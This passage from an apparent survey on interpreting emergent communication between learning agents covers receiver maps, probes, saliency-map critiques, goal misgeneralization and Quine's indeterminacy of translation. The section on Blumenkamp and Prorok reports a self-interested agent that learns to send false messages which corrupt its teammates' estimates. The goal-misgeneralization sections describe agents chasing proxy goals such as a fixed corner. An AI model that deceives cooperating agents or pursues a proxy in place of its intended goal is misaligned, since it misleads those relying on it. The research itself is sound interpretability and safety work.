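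A message can also have the opposite fault: it is accurate but contains nothing useful. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both always say 50%. These reports are correct, but they never vary, so even an attentive receiver could learn nothing from them.

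Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, studied signals closer to invented words. They told pairs of language-model agents to exchange ten numbers, with no assigned meaning, before choosing whether to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. To test whether the receivers acted on the numbers, they estimated the mutual information between numbers and actions and compared it with the values expected from random pairing. This comparison is necessary because estimates from a limited sample are rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated events.

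The agents' actions depended on numbers that other agents had written. When the researchers injected random numbers, the dependence disappeared in single games and fell to chance level in repeated ones. This is evidence that the agents listened to each other, though it is weaker than the evidence from swapping messages within otherwise identical games would be. Agent 2 wrote its numbers after seeing agent 1's, so a link between agent 2's numbers and agent 1's action might partly reflect what agent 1 itself had written. The effect on cooperation differed from model to model, so the numbers had no common meaning that would predict a receiver's action.

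Other researchers do swap messages within a fixed conversation. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the instructions and earlier conversation unchanged and inserts one of two standard messages from the partner, much as a receiver map compares two words at one cell. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) also change a message and record the new answer, but they then restore some of the receiver's internal values from its run with the original message. If the original answer returns, those values are enough to reproduce the original message's effect, which helps locate where in the network the receiver uses the message.

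## Maps for continuous messages and first-person views

Receiver maps require running the receiver with every word in every cell, which is practical for four words and 25 cells. If a message is a pair of real numbers, trying 100 values of each would require 10,000 maps. A receiver that sees a 3D scene through a camera has a heading as well as a location. If it turns in steps of 30°, it can face 12 ways, so testing a single message in every direction at points 0.25 metres apart on a floor of 10 by 10 metres would take 19,200 runs. The receiver usually has a memory too, so its response also depends on what it saw earlier.

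Researchers therefore tend to work from records of play, looking for a relation between messages and the situations in which agents sent them. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that decoding learned messages may amount to finding patterns, or to aligning the agents' internal spaces to spot similar messages. How the researcher draws the plan can affect whether a pattern is visible.

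### Around the building or around the agent

A plan of the building keeps the walls in place and marks where in the building the goal was. A plan around the agent puts the agent at the centre, facing up the page, and marks where the goal was from its point of view. Suppose the goal is dx metres east and dy metres north of an agent whose heading is θ, measured clockwise from north. Its position around the agent is then

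right = dx cos θ − dy sin θ
ahead = dx sin θ + dy cos θ,

where negative values mean left and behind.

In this example, the floor has 5 × 5 cells, with columns numbered from the west and rows from the south. One sender uses word F when the goal is in the cell directly in front of the receiver. Another uses word C when the goal is in the floor's central cell.

| Receiver | F: goal in the building | F: goal from the receiver | C: goal in the building | C: goal from the receiver |
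|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Column 3, row 2, facing north** | column 3, row 3 | 1 ahead | column 3, row 3 | 1 ahead |
| **Column 3, row 4, facing north** | column 3, row 5 | 1 ahead | column 3, row 3 | 1 behind |
| **Column 2, row 3, facing south** | column 2, row 2 | 1 ahead | column 3, row 3 | 1 to the left |
| **Column 4, row 3, facing south** | column 4, row 2 | 1 ahead | column 3, row 3 | 1 to the right |

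On the building plan, F is scattered over four cells and looks meaningless, but on a plan drawn around the receiver it always falls in the same place. C is scattered on the receiver's plan and falls in one place on the building plan, so a researcher who drew only one kind of plan would miss one of the two codes.

Agents that invent spatial words face the same problem. In *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, Steels and Loetzsch (2008) had robots invent words for how a ball rolled. When both robots used the same camera image, they succeeded in 90% of games. When each used its own camera, they succeeded in fewer than 10%, because a ball that rolls left for one robot may roll right for the other. Success returned to 90% once each robot could locate its partner and calculate how the scene looked from there.

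At that stage a speaker could describe the ball from either side without saying which, and the hearer tried both. A plan drawn only from the speaker's side would have mixed two patterns. In a further experiment, the robots also had to express the viewpoint, and they invented separate words for "from my side" and "from your side".

### A guide with a floor plan

In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) studied messages about places in 3D scans of real buildings. One agent, the navigator, must reach coloured cylinders in a set order. It receives colour and depth images from its own viewpoint, and the colour of its current goal. At each step it moves forward 0.25 metres, turns 30° or declares that it has found the goal, and a false declaration ends the episode in failure.

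The other agent, the oracle, cannot move. It has a floor plan that shows the free space, the position and colour of every goal, and the navigator's position and heading. The navigator knows which of the eight colours it needs. The two agents exchange messages twice before each of the navigator's actions.

Patel and colleagues compared two channels. On the first, a message can be any vector of two real numbers. On the second, the sender gives two words the weights p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1. The receiver has a learned vector for each word, w₁ and w₂, and computes p₁w₁ + p₂w₂. The researchers also tried training agents to send one discrete word at a time, but those agents failed to learn.

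Progress is the share of goals that the navigator finds. The last column lowers the score for roundabout routes.

| | One goal | Two goals | Three goals | Three goals, adjusted for route length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 56% | 39% | 26% | 16% |
| **Random vectors** | 59% | 40% | 28% | 18% |
| **Random word weights** | 50% | 31% | 24% | 16% |
| **Free vectors** | 87% | 77% | 63% | 39% |
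| **Weighted words** | 85% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| **One agent with the map** | 89% | 80% | 70% | 52% |

With three goals, messages more than doubled progress, and the pair with weighted words found as many goals as a single agent that had the map. Surprisingly, weighted words did better than free vectors, even though a message of two weighted words contains only one independent number (p₂ is always 1 − p₁) and a free vector contains two. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the channel. The gap in progress narrowed with longer messages. With four elements, free vectors reached 68% and weighted words stayed at 70%.

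The agents had trained on series of three goals, but weighted words also did better than free vectors on longer series. For four and five goals, weighted words reached 63% and 52% according to the main text, but 50% and 35% according to a table in the supplement. Free vectors reached 41% and 26%.

### Probing the messages

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict something about the sender's situation from its message. A linear probe gives each possible answer c the score

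s(c) = w(c) · m + b(c)

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights w(c) and the constant b(c). Such a simple classifier can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the information must be fairly plain in the message.

A linear probe identified the goal's colour from the navigator's first free vector 69.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight equally common colours. Another probe predicted the goal's direction from the oracle's second vector with 58% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Patel and colleagues gave this probe four possible answers, from roughly ahead to roughly behind, and combined left and right because their plot for this message was nearly symmetrical. High values of the message's first number went with goals far behind the navigator, and high values of the second with goals close in front.

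The oracle reports left and right in its first message of each step. In episodes with a single goal, one number in that message indicates whether the goal is on the left, and the other whether it is on the right. A probe choosing among eight directions was correct 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A researcher who plotted only the second message would think the oracle left this information out.

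These accuracies may be slightly too high. Each data point is one step of an episode, and neighbouring steps are very similar. If the steps were split randomly into training and test sets, the test set contained near-copies of the training data. Patel and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the steps of an episode in the same set.

For weighted words, they sorted the oracle's messages into three symbols by p₁: below 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.8, and above 0.8. The symbols occupy three regions around the navigator. The low symbol mostly means that the goal is behind and out of view, the middle one that it is close in front, and the high one that it is farther ahead. A classifier given only the goal's position relative to the navigator predicted the symbol with 89% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance.

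This classifier works in the opposite direction from the probes, and their results are easy to confuse. Patel and colleagues could also predict the navigator's symbol from the goal's colour almost perfectly. That accuracy is much higher than 69.7%, but it doesn't mean the symbol identifies the colour, because the navigator uses one symbol for red, white and black goals and another for the other five colours. Someone guessing the colour from the symbol would be right only a quarter of the time.

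If an episode has two goals with colours from the same group, the oracle can't tell from this symbol which one the navigator wants. This is true of 13 of the 28 possible pairs of different colours. In these cases, the classifier predicted the oracle's symbol from the current goal's position 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the colours came from different groups. Because the colours are drawn at random, the difference is modest evidence that the oracle acts on the navigator's message.

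Sorting weights into symbols discards any differences within each range. Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2019), who had used the same channel earlier in *Two Body Problem*, warned that agents with only two words may still use the whole continuous range. Their agents had to find a television in a simulated living room and lift it together. To interpret the messages, the researchers kept the weights as numbers and fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of an event change with each weight.

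When the weight of word 1 in an agent's first message rises from 0 to 1, the odds that the agent is within two metres of the television increase by a factor of e^1.23, or about 3.4. When the larger of the two agents' weights in the second message rises from 0 to 1, the odds that an agent tries to lift fall to about a third. So the agents seem to signal that they are ready to lift by both sending low weights. A floor plan of where they sent each message would show this poorly, because readiness depends on both agents at once.

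The regions around Patel and colleagues' navigator come partly from the design. The program shifts and rotates the floor plan to put the navigator at the centre, facing a fixed direction, before passing it to the oracle's network. The network therefore starts with positions relative to the navigator and would need extra computation to describe places by their location in the building. In early trials, Patel and colleagues withheld the navigator's position from the oracle, and the agents failed to learn.

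A map centered on the agent also lets researchers combine episodes from different buildings, which have no common floor plan. Patel and colleagues did draw the symbols on the floor plans of individual buildings, along the navigator's path. On these plans, the symbol changes as the navigator turns or approaches the goal, even though the goal doesn't move. As with word F, the pattern is visible only from the navigator's point of view.

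### Does the navigator act on the symbols?

The probes and regions describe what the oracle sends. To find out whether the navigator responds, Patel and colleagues counted its actions after each symbol:

| Oracle's symbol | Usual position of the goal | Found | Forward | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | behind, out of view | 0.8% | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| **Middle** | close in front | 0.3% | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% |
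| **High** | farther ahead | 0.0% | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% |

They take this as a sign of positive listening, because the navigator moves forward more often when the goal is far ahead. But the goal's position affects both the symbol and the action, so a navigator that ignored every message and moved forward more often when it saw a distant goal could produce much the same table.

One column also fits poorly with the meanings given to the symbols. The navigator more often declares the goal found after the symbol for goals behind it than after the symbol for goals close in front. Patel and colleagues point out only that it never does so after the high symbol.

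Patel and colleagues tested the effect of replacing the oracle's messages with random ones. Performance did not change when the oracle sent random messages whenever the goal was in the navigator's view, but random messages throughout the episode left progress about as low as no messages. The messages therefore seem to help mainly while the goal is out of sight. They did not report a test that inserted each symbol in turn while the navigator's image and memory stayed fixed.

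Second, they put a false goal in the scene and left the oracle's map unchanged. Progress fell to 29%, and to 7% when adjusted for route length. They don't say how many goals these episodes had, but with either channel, progress was normally at least 63% on one to three goals. The navigator evidently relied more on its camera than on the oracle's messages, but this test alone doesn't rule out that it gave the messages some weight. The test with random messages is better evidence that it ignored them.

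These results also affect how to interpret the three regions. The oracle uses two of its three symbols mainly for goals in the navigator's field of view, and Patel and colleagues suggest that precise information may be more useful there. But the navigator doesn't need messages about a goal it can see. The distinction between near and far should matter only when a wall or furniture hides a goal ahead, and the plan doesn't separate hidden goals from visible ones.

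### Where messages cluster

Longer vectors are harder to plot one number at a time. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, faced this problem with simulated cars crossing a road junction on a 14 × 14 grid. Each car can advance or brake. It sees only the cells next to it and receives the average of the vectors the other cars send. In the simplest version of the network, messages reduced the share of runs with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2%.

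The researchers examined the cars' messages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted the messages along the first two directions, most were close to zero, and the rest formed distinct clusters. They chose three clusters and ran the simulation with only two cars, recording both cars' locations and messages whenever one car braked.

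Messages in two of the clusters each came from one location, and messages in the third came from two. All three clusters were associated with the other car braking at places where it might otherwise cause a collision. The resulting plan combines a sender map with part of a receiver map, since it shows where one car was when it sent the message and where the other braked.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded only moments when a car braked, so the plan doesn't show how often a car received the same message and kept going. Another of their plots shows that cars arriving from the left never gave way to the others, so a message that went with braking on one road may have had no such effect on another.

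They also plotted the average length of the message vector at each cell, and one cell on each of the four approach roads stood out. The plot shows where cars send strong signals, but it can't distinguish between messages of the same length, even very different ones.

A plan of the junction suits this task because there is only one junction and each car's input includes its exact location. For some clusters, there is no such plan. *HyLaT* (2026) describes language-model agents that exchange both text and vectors. The vectors cluster by subject across five datasets, although the model received no subject labels. This shows that the vectors differ between subjects, but not which facts they carry about a particular problem. *HyLaT* also examines which earlier vectors the agents attended to, with the caution that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

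### Pictures decoded from messages

Researchers can also train a network to turn a message into a picture, as Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) did for the listener in *Emergent Communication with World Models*. In their task, the speaker sees a whole gridworld with a forked path and a flag in one of two corridors. The listener sees one cell in each direction and has time to explore only one corridor, so without messages it can succeed only half the time.

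Their listener interprets a message before it acts:

1. It compresses its current view into a short code.
2. It combines this code with the message to form a belief, which is a vector that it keeps in memory.
3. It learns to predict from the belief the codes of the views it will have later in the episode.
4. It chooses its actions from the belief and its current view.

The network also learns to turn codes back into images. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky applied this decoder to the belief, so they could fix a word and see what it led the listener to expect. They followed one word through training and found that the early images showed only the general look of the game, while later ones showed the flag in the right-hand corridor.

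The final pictures show the path to the flag as well as the flag. The listener learns what a word means from everything it sees afterwards, and in this game the flag and its corridor always appear together. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky expect the pictures to narrow to the flag if the surroundings vary more. They acknowledge that the difference between "go left" and "the flag is down the left corridor" doesn't matter in their game, and the pictures don't distinguish the two. A picture of the belief also doesn't show which parts of it the listener uses to choose its actions.

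Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, decoded the messages that agents send. In two of their tasks, six agents must together cover a floor of 24 × 24 cells, and in the third, 16 agents must reach separate goals without blocking one another. Each agent encodes its local map as a vector and sends the vector to its neighbours. The map shows either the cells the agent has already covered or its goal. It is centred on the agent but does not turn with it.

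The researchers trained a decoder to redraw the local map from the vector. They kept only about a tenth of the time steps to avoid near-copies in the data. They scored the redrawn maps by average precision, which is 1 when the decoder ranks every marked cell above every unmarked one. They then replaced one cooperative agent with an agent that learned to maximise its own reward, while the others stopped learning.

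| Task | Precision for cooperative agents | Precision for the self-interested agent | Cooperative team's return with messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covering the floor** | 0.82 | 0.29 | 67.1 | 63.2 |
| **Covering one half of the floor** | 0.66 | 0.11 | 52.9 | 38.9 |
| **Reaching separate goals** | 1.00 | 0.32 | 29.1 | 22.4 |

The last two columns are for teams without a self-interested agent. The easiest messages to decode were not the most useful. Messages raised the return by 36% in the second task, where precision was lowest, and by only 6% in the first.

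Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that the self-interested agent sends false information. Low precision alone would not prove this, because they trained the decoder only on cooperative agents' vectors, so an agent that reported the truth in a different code would also score badly. But the other agents had stopped learning and still read every vector in the old code, so a message that was false in that code could mislead them. In the first task, communicating raised the self-interested agent's return from 45.5 to 103.7, while the others' average return fell from 58.6 to 45.6.

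The researchers also trained a decoder on what the agents compute after combining all the messages, including an estimate of the area the whole team has covered. In one example, the precision of a cooperative agent's estimate was 0.84 without the self-interested agent's messages and 0.38 with them. The false reports had changed the receivers' own estimates of which parts of the floor were covered, which a decoder trained on messages alone could not have shown.

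## Why a single map can be misread

A receiver's network outputs an action for any cell and any word, including pairs that never occurred in training, and a receiver map draws all these actions the same way.

### Cells the receiver hardly ever visits

In the corridor, the sender uses B for goals on the right. After hearing B, a receiver that has learned this code and explores on 5% of its moves will step left from cell 3 only 2.5% of the time. It therefore chooses a move in cell 2 in about one round in 40 with B, compared with nearly one in two with A. Training has corrected its arrow in cell 2 far more often for A than for B, but a difference map between the two words relies equally on both arrows.

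The arrow for B may even get worse with training. Because a receiver in cell 2 nearly always has word A, it loses little by going left from there whatever the word. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding, which happens when an agent's own routine creates a correlation that holds only along its usual routes. They trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal, visible only in the starting cell, showed which of two goals was correct. The agents learned a separate path for each signal, so they could forget the signal and rely on their location. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. On a map, the signal might seem to affect only the first move, though it determined the whole route.

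In these experiments, agents trained with PPO, which learns only from recent behaviour, first got better at the icy maze and then worse as they settled into a routine. Q-learners that trained on 100,000 stored experiences remained good at it, but those that stored only the latest 10,000 did not. Communicating agents trained without replaying stored experiences, like those of Foerster and colleagues, lack this protection.

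Unfamiliar positions can cause much higher failure rates. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) started simulated robots from positions that other well-trained robots had reached during successful runs. Humanoid robots trained with PPO failed 3.9% of the time in normal tests but 81.6% of the time from these positions. Four-legged robots, which balance more easily, failed only 3.5% of the time. A floor of 25 cells is much simpler than a humanoid body, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many arrows on a gridworld map are wrong.

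One remedy is to shade each cell by how often the receiver chose a move there with that word during training. On a difference map, the shading should follow the smaller of the two counts. Another remedy is to start test rounds in random cells and check whether the receiver still reaches the goal. If it often fails, the arrows still describe the network correctly, but the arrows in rarely visited cells are poor evidence of what the word means.

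### Receivers that remember

A map with one arrow per cell assumes that the receiver does the same thing on every visit. This was true of Kajić and colleagues' receiver, which always took the same turn at the end of the left corridor in Pong. A receiver with memory could search the upper branch first, then come back and search the lower one if it hadn't found the goal. If the goal is equally likely to be in either branch, this receiver goes up in every round and down in half of them, so its average arrow points up with length 1/3. A receiver that chose at random, going up two-thirds of the time, would have the same arrow but would often search the same branch twice.

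The remedy is to replay histories from real episodes. The researcher feeds the network a recorded sequence of observations that ends in cell x, then records its next move with each word. Averaged over histories h, the policy is

π(a | x, m) = Σₕ P(h | x) π(a | h, m).

Separate maps for first and later visits would show the receiver's search of the two branches. The receiver's histories must be the same for every word, or a difference map would mix the effect of the word with the effect of the receiver's earlier actions.

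If the word arrives at every step, the researcher must also decide how much of the history to change. Changing only the latest word leaves the old one in the receiver's memory. Changing every copy creates a history where the receiver heard B and walked left, which rarely happens in play. The researcher can instead change the word at the start and let the round run, which produces a realistic history. However, the receiver may then visit different cells, making it difficult to compare the results cell by cell.

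Averages can mislead even without memory. *EnQuery* (2024) maps a navigation policy by placing a robot in each cell, facing the goal, and letting it turn on the spot until its heading settles. If the heading keeps swinging, the map shows the middle of the range. If a robot swung between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, its arrow could therefore point straight at the obstacle.

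### Effects that depend on the context

A word's effect can depend on other words, on other agents or on objects in view. Suppose two senders direct a receiver from the centre of a floor. Sender 1 says P if the goal is in the upper left or lower right quarter, and Q if it is in one of the other two. Sender 2 says L for left or R for right. The receiver always begins by moving up or down:

| | Sender 2 says L | Sender 2 says R | Average |
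|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of up after P** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Probability of up after Q** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Difference between P and Q** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In a map that averages over sender 2's words, sender 1's word appears to do nothing, even though it always changes the move. The researcher can draw a separate map for each of sender 2's words, or average the absolute differences, which gives 1 here instead of 0.

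When there are too many contexts to map, changing one feature at a time shows which features matter. Mini and colleagues did this with a network that solved mazes to reach a piece of cheese. They calculated how the cheese changed the network's internal values in one maze, then subtracted that change while the network ran, which made it ignore the cheese. The subtraction also worked in a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place. In other mazes, it seemed to work only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. So its effect depended on where the cheese was, and apparently not on the walls.

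Some contexts, like unvisited cells, are unfamiliar to the receiver. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that an agent's value estimates are highly unreliable for combinations of objects it has never met. More exploration does not help if the training environment never contains those combinations.

### Inputs that never occur in play

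Unfamiliar inputs other than blank messages can also disturb a network. Researchers who study game-playing agents have a similar problem with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. They often make these maps by blurring or masking part of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that the game could never produce such a screen, so the network's response to it may be meaningless. They instead change the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen.

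For invented words, the equivalent is to move the goal and let the sender choose a new word, so that the receiver gets a word the sender would use in that situation. But this tests both agents at once, so the researcher still needs to insert words by hand to study the receiver alone.

Moving an agent can also change more than the researcher intends. Atrey and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention and give teleporting the agent as an example. Every receiver map relies on teleporting, which is safe when the receiver's only inputs are its cell and the word. If the receiver has a camera, teleporting also changes which objects it sees, and if it has a memory, what it remembers may not fit its new location.

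### Many phrases for the same arrows

Even a map with none of these faults needs interpretation. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who want to know what a machine is referring to with the "radical translator" imagined by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in 1960. The translator meets someone whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai".

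Quine's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* presents it, has six steps:

1. The translator's only evidence is behaviour, such as whether the speaker agrees when she asks "Gavagai?" in various circumstances.
2. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. All three translations therefore fit the speaker's answers.
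3. More questions do not help. The translator could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the word she translates as "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit", so a yes would also fit "rabbit part".
4. Incompatible translations therefore fit all the behaviour there could ever be.
5. If there is a fact about which translation is correct, physical facts must settle it, and the relevant physical facts are those about behaviour.
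6. So there is no such fact.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves room for rival theories in every science, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is different because it would remain open even if we knew every physical truth. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on step 5. Other philosophers, including Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, tried to improve the test in step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* separates this argument, which concerns what individual words refer to, from the bolder claim that whole sentences have rival translations with different overall meanings. Quine later called the bolder claim a conjecture.

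A researcher with a trained network has far better evidence than Quine's translator. If the receiver has no memory, the researcher can get its complete policy by running it with every word in every cell. But Quine had already allowed for this kind of evidence, because he counted dispositions (what a speaker would do in circumstances that may never arise) among the physical facts. Interventions reveal dispositions that ordinary play does not, but they can't distinguish between two glosses that predict the same behaviour in every possible situation.

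In a building with four rooms, "the goal is in room 1" and "the goal is not in room 2, 3 or 4" are true in exactly the same situations. Adding a fifth room would distinguish them, provided the agents could perceive it. No building could distinguish "the goal is in room 1" from "the goal is in a part of room 1", but an engineer can ignore this difference because readings like these never lead to different predictions. Quine accepted that translation works in practice and that people have good practical reasons to choose "rabbit".

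Choosing the most natural gloss is riskier with a network. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that learners who rank possible meanings by plausibility can learn words even if there are infinitely many candidates. This ranking helps if speaker and learner find the same meanings plausible. Kajić and colleagues' sender had no information about which cells were neighbours, so there is no particular reason to expect it to favour meanings that seem natural to people. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) argues that an AI system's contents might have no human equivalent, in which case no gloss would be right.

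### Finding a case where two glosses disagree

If two glosses make different predictions in some layout, the researcher should test the receiver there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such a layout a distinguishing level. In one of its games, agents earn reward for opening chests, and each chest requires a key. An agent that also values keys for their own sake behaves much like a correctly trained one when there are three keys and ten chests, but with ten keys and three chests it usually makes long detours to collect keys it doesn't need.

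*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" described its training equally well. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Changing the layout is a useful test only if it can change what the agent does. Kajić and colleagues' receiver saw its own cell and the word but not the walls, so moving a wall would not have changed any arrow. With such a receiver, the researcher has to change the starting cell.

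In the corridor, A could mean "go left" or "the goal is in cell 1 or 2." Both readings predict the same move from every cell except cell 1. If the receiver starts there and the goal is in cell 2, it moves into the wall under the first reading and right under the second.

But the receiver never had to choose a move in cell 1 after A during training, so its arrow there may be arbitrary. This problem is common, because if training had often included a case where the glosses disagreed, reward would have favoured one of them. The arrows that could distinguish two glosses therefore tend to be among the least reliable on the map.

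A researcher can deal with this by training many pairs of agents from different random seeds and translating their words into a common code before comparing them. If nearly all the receivers go right from cell 1, the gloss about the goal's location predicts behaviour beyond the training data. If half go right and half walk into the wall, training did not determine what receivers do in that cell, and neither gloss should extend to it.

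Training on more varied cases removes the ambiguity for new agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated a video game experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. But retraining produces a different agent, so it can't show which interpretation fitted the first one.

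### What happened when researchers tested their explanations

Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers test explanations based on saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations of their own. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The gap often stands out on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the gap should still stand out when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became less salient when the researchers moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. The saliency depended on the gap's position, so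 it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to aim at gaps in general.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers changed the score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. These changes affected the agent's reward by different amounts but left the saliency pattern almost the same, so a researcher could not have predicted from the map which changes would do the most harm.

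The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance and saliency are essentially unrelated. For one of the five enemies, saliency did rise as it approached during ordinary play (r = −0.275), but the relation disappeared when the researchers moved that enemy themselves (r = −0.028). Data from ordinary play alone would therefore have given statistical support to a false explanation.

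Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses but not to confirm them. They tested agents trained with one algorithm on two games. Policy maps have an advantage over saliency maps because an arrow records the agent's action directly. But a gloss still goes beyond what the arrows show, just as "aims at gaps" goes beyond what the heat map shows. Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each explanation as a claim about what the agent has learned and what it will therefore do. For an invented word, the claim might be that the receiver has learned to head for the upper left room and will therefore go up from the bottom left corner.

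Such tests are still uncommon. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers typically make saliency maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only ten works on visual analysis of policies, fewer than on any other way of explaining policies.

In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a map of arrows on people. Their program advises a taxi driver in a gridworld. It draws an arrow for the best action in every cell, and the arrow is darker where the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is larger. The shading shows how much the choice seems to matter, not how well training covered the cell. The program also shows a heat map of demand and a list of the factors behind its predictions.

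Twenty-eight people played the game once with this display and once with a set of saliency maps. They were more satisfied with the display and took 27% less time to choose an action. Their average reward was also higher (98.2 versus 90.2), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The arrows may not explain all of these differences, since the display contained other information. The study also didn't test whether people understood the policy correctly, for example by asking them to predict the agent's move in a new situation.

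Checking an explanation directly requires a system whose workings are already known. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built two versions of the Atari games console for this purpose. Both exactly reproduce a reference version on 64 games. They cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor. The methods found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised.

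The console is the known system here, and an agent trained to play on it would still need explaining. A similar check for policy maps would be much simpler. A researcher could program a receiver to follow a rule such as "go to the upper left room", draw its maps in the usual way, and see whether colleagues who don't know the rule can work it out from the maps.

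## When agents succeed together without sharing a meaning

Researchers usually give a word one meaning for the whole group of agents. They write that A means "left" in the agents' language, as if every agent that sends or receives A treats it the same way. The usual argument is that agents who coordinate through words must use them in matching ways, and so must share their meanings. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, found this assumption in research on artificial agents, on people, and on mixed groups of both. In mixed groups, researchers can't compare the parties' interpretations directly, so success is almost the only evidence they have of shared meaning.

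The argument can fail when agents both send and receive. Suppose the goal is on the left or the right, and two agents have these habits:

| | Word for a goal on the left | Word for a goal on the right | Move after hearing A | Move after hearing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | A | B | right | left |
| **Agent 2** | B | A | left | right |

Agent 1 says A when it sees a goal on the left and B when it sees one on the right, and agent 2 goes to the correct side each time. Agent 2 says B for a goal on the left and A for one on the right, and agent 1 also goes to the correct side. The pair never fails, yet the two agents disagree about both words, as senders and as receivers. If either agent were paired with a copy of itself, the copy would misunderstand both words and go to the wrong side.

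To succeed, each agent's responses must fit the other agent's words, but an agent's words don't have to fit its own responses. The pair has a separate code for each direction, and either code would be a perfect signalling system in Lewis's game. Since that game has n! perfect codes for n words and n situations, two codes that the agents settle on independently match with probability 1/n!, which is one in two for two words and one in 24 for four.

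### A game played from separate rooms

Kondylidis and colleagues tested how often this happens in a game with two states (red and green) and two actions (opening and closing a switch). One agent sees the state and sends a signal. The other, in a separate environment, receives the signal and chooses an action. Both get a reward of 1 if the action fits the state and −1 if it doesn't. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the state, and neither knows which action fits which state. Each agent plays both roles. It keeps a running total of the reward for each pair of state and signal when sending, and a separate total for each pair of signal and action when receiving.

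Kondylidis and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with two agents. After 10,000 episodes, the pairs earned the full reward. To find out whether the agents in each pair agreed, the researchers checked whether the sender, on hearing its own signal, would have chosen the same action as the receiver. They describe this as meeting the sender's intent, but a sender that doesn't know which action is right can hardly intend one. The measure compares the two agents' policies as receivers.

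On average, the sender's intent was met in only 49% of episodes. It was always met in about 40% of runs and never met in about 40%. The standard deviation across runs was 0.49, almost the largest possible, so nearly every run probably ended at one extreme, and both 40% figures may be too low. We would expect an even split if each direction of talk settled on one of two codes by chance.

An agent that wrongly assumed agreement would also draw false conclusions about its environment. Suppose the correct response to red is to open the switch. Agent 1 sees red and says A, agent 2 opens the switch, and both get their reward. If agent 1 closes the switch when it hears A, and assumes agent 2 does the same, it will infer that the correct response to red is to close the switch.

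In the second half of each run, the researchers changed who could interact:

| Agents in the first 10,000 episodes | Reward | Alignment | Change | Reward after 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 1.00 | 0.48 | a third agent joins | 0.80 |
| **Three, all interacting** | 0.99 | 0.98 | a fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| **Three, two of which never interact** | 0.99 | 0.68 | those two start to interact | 0.71 |

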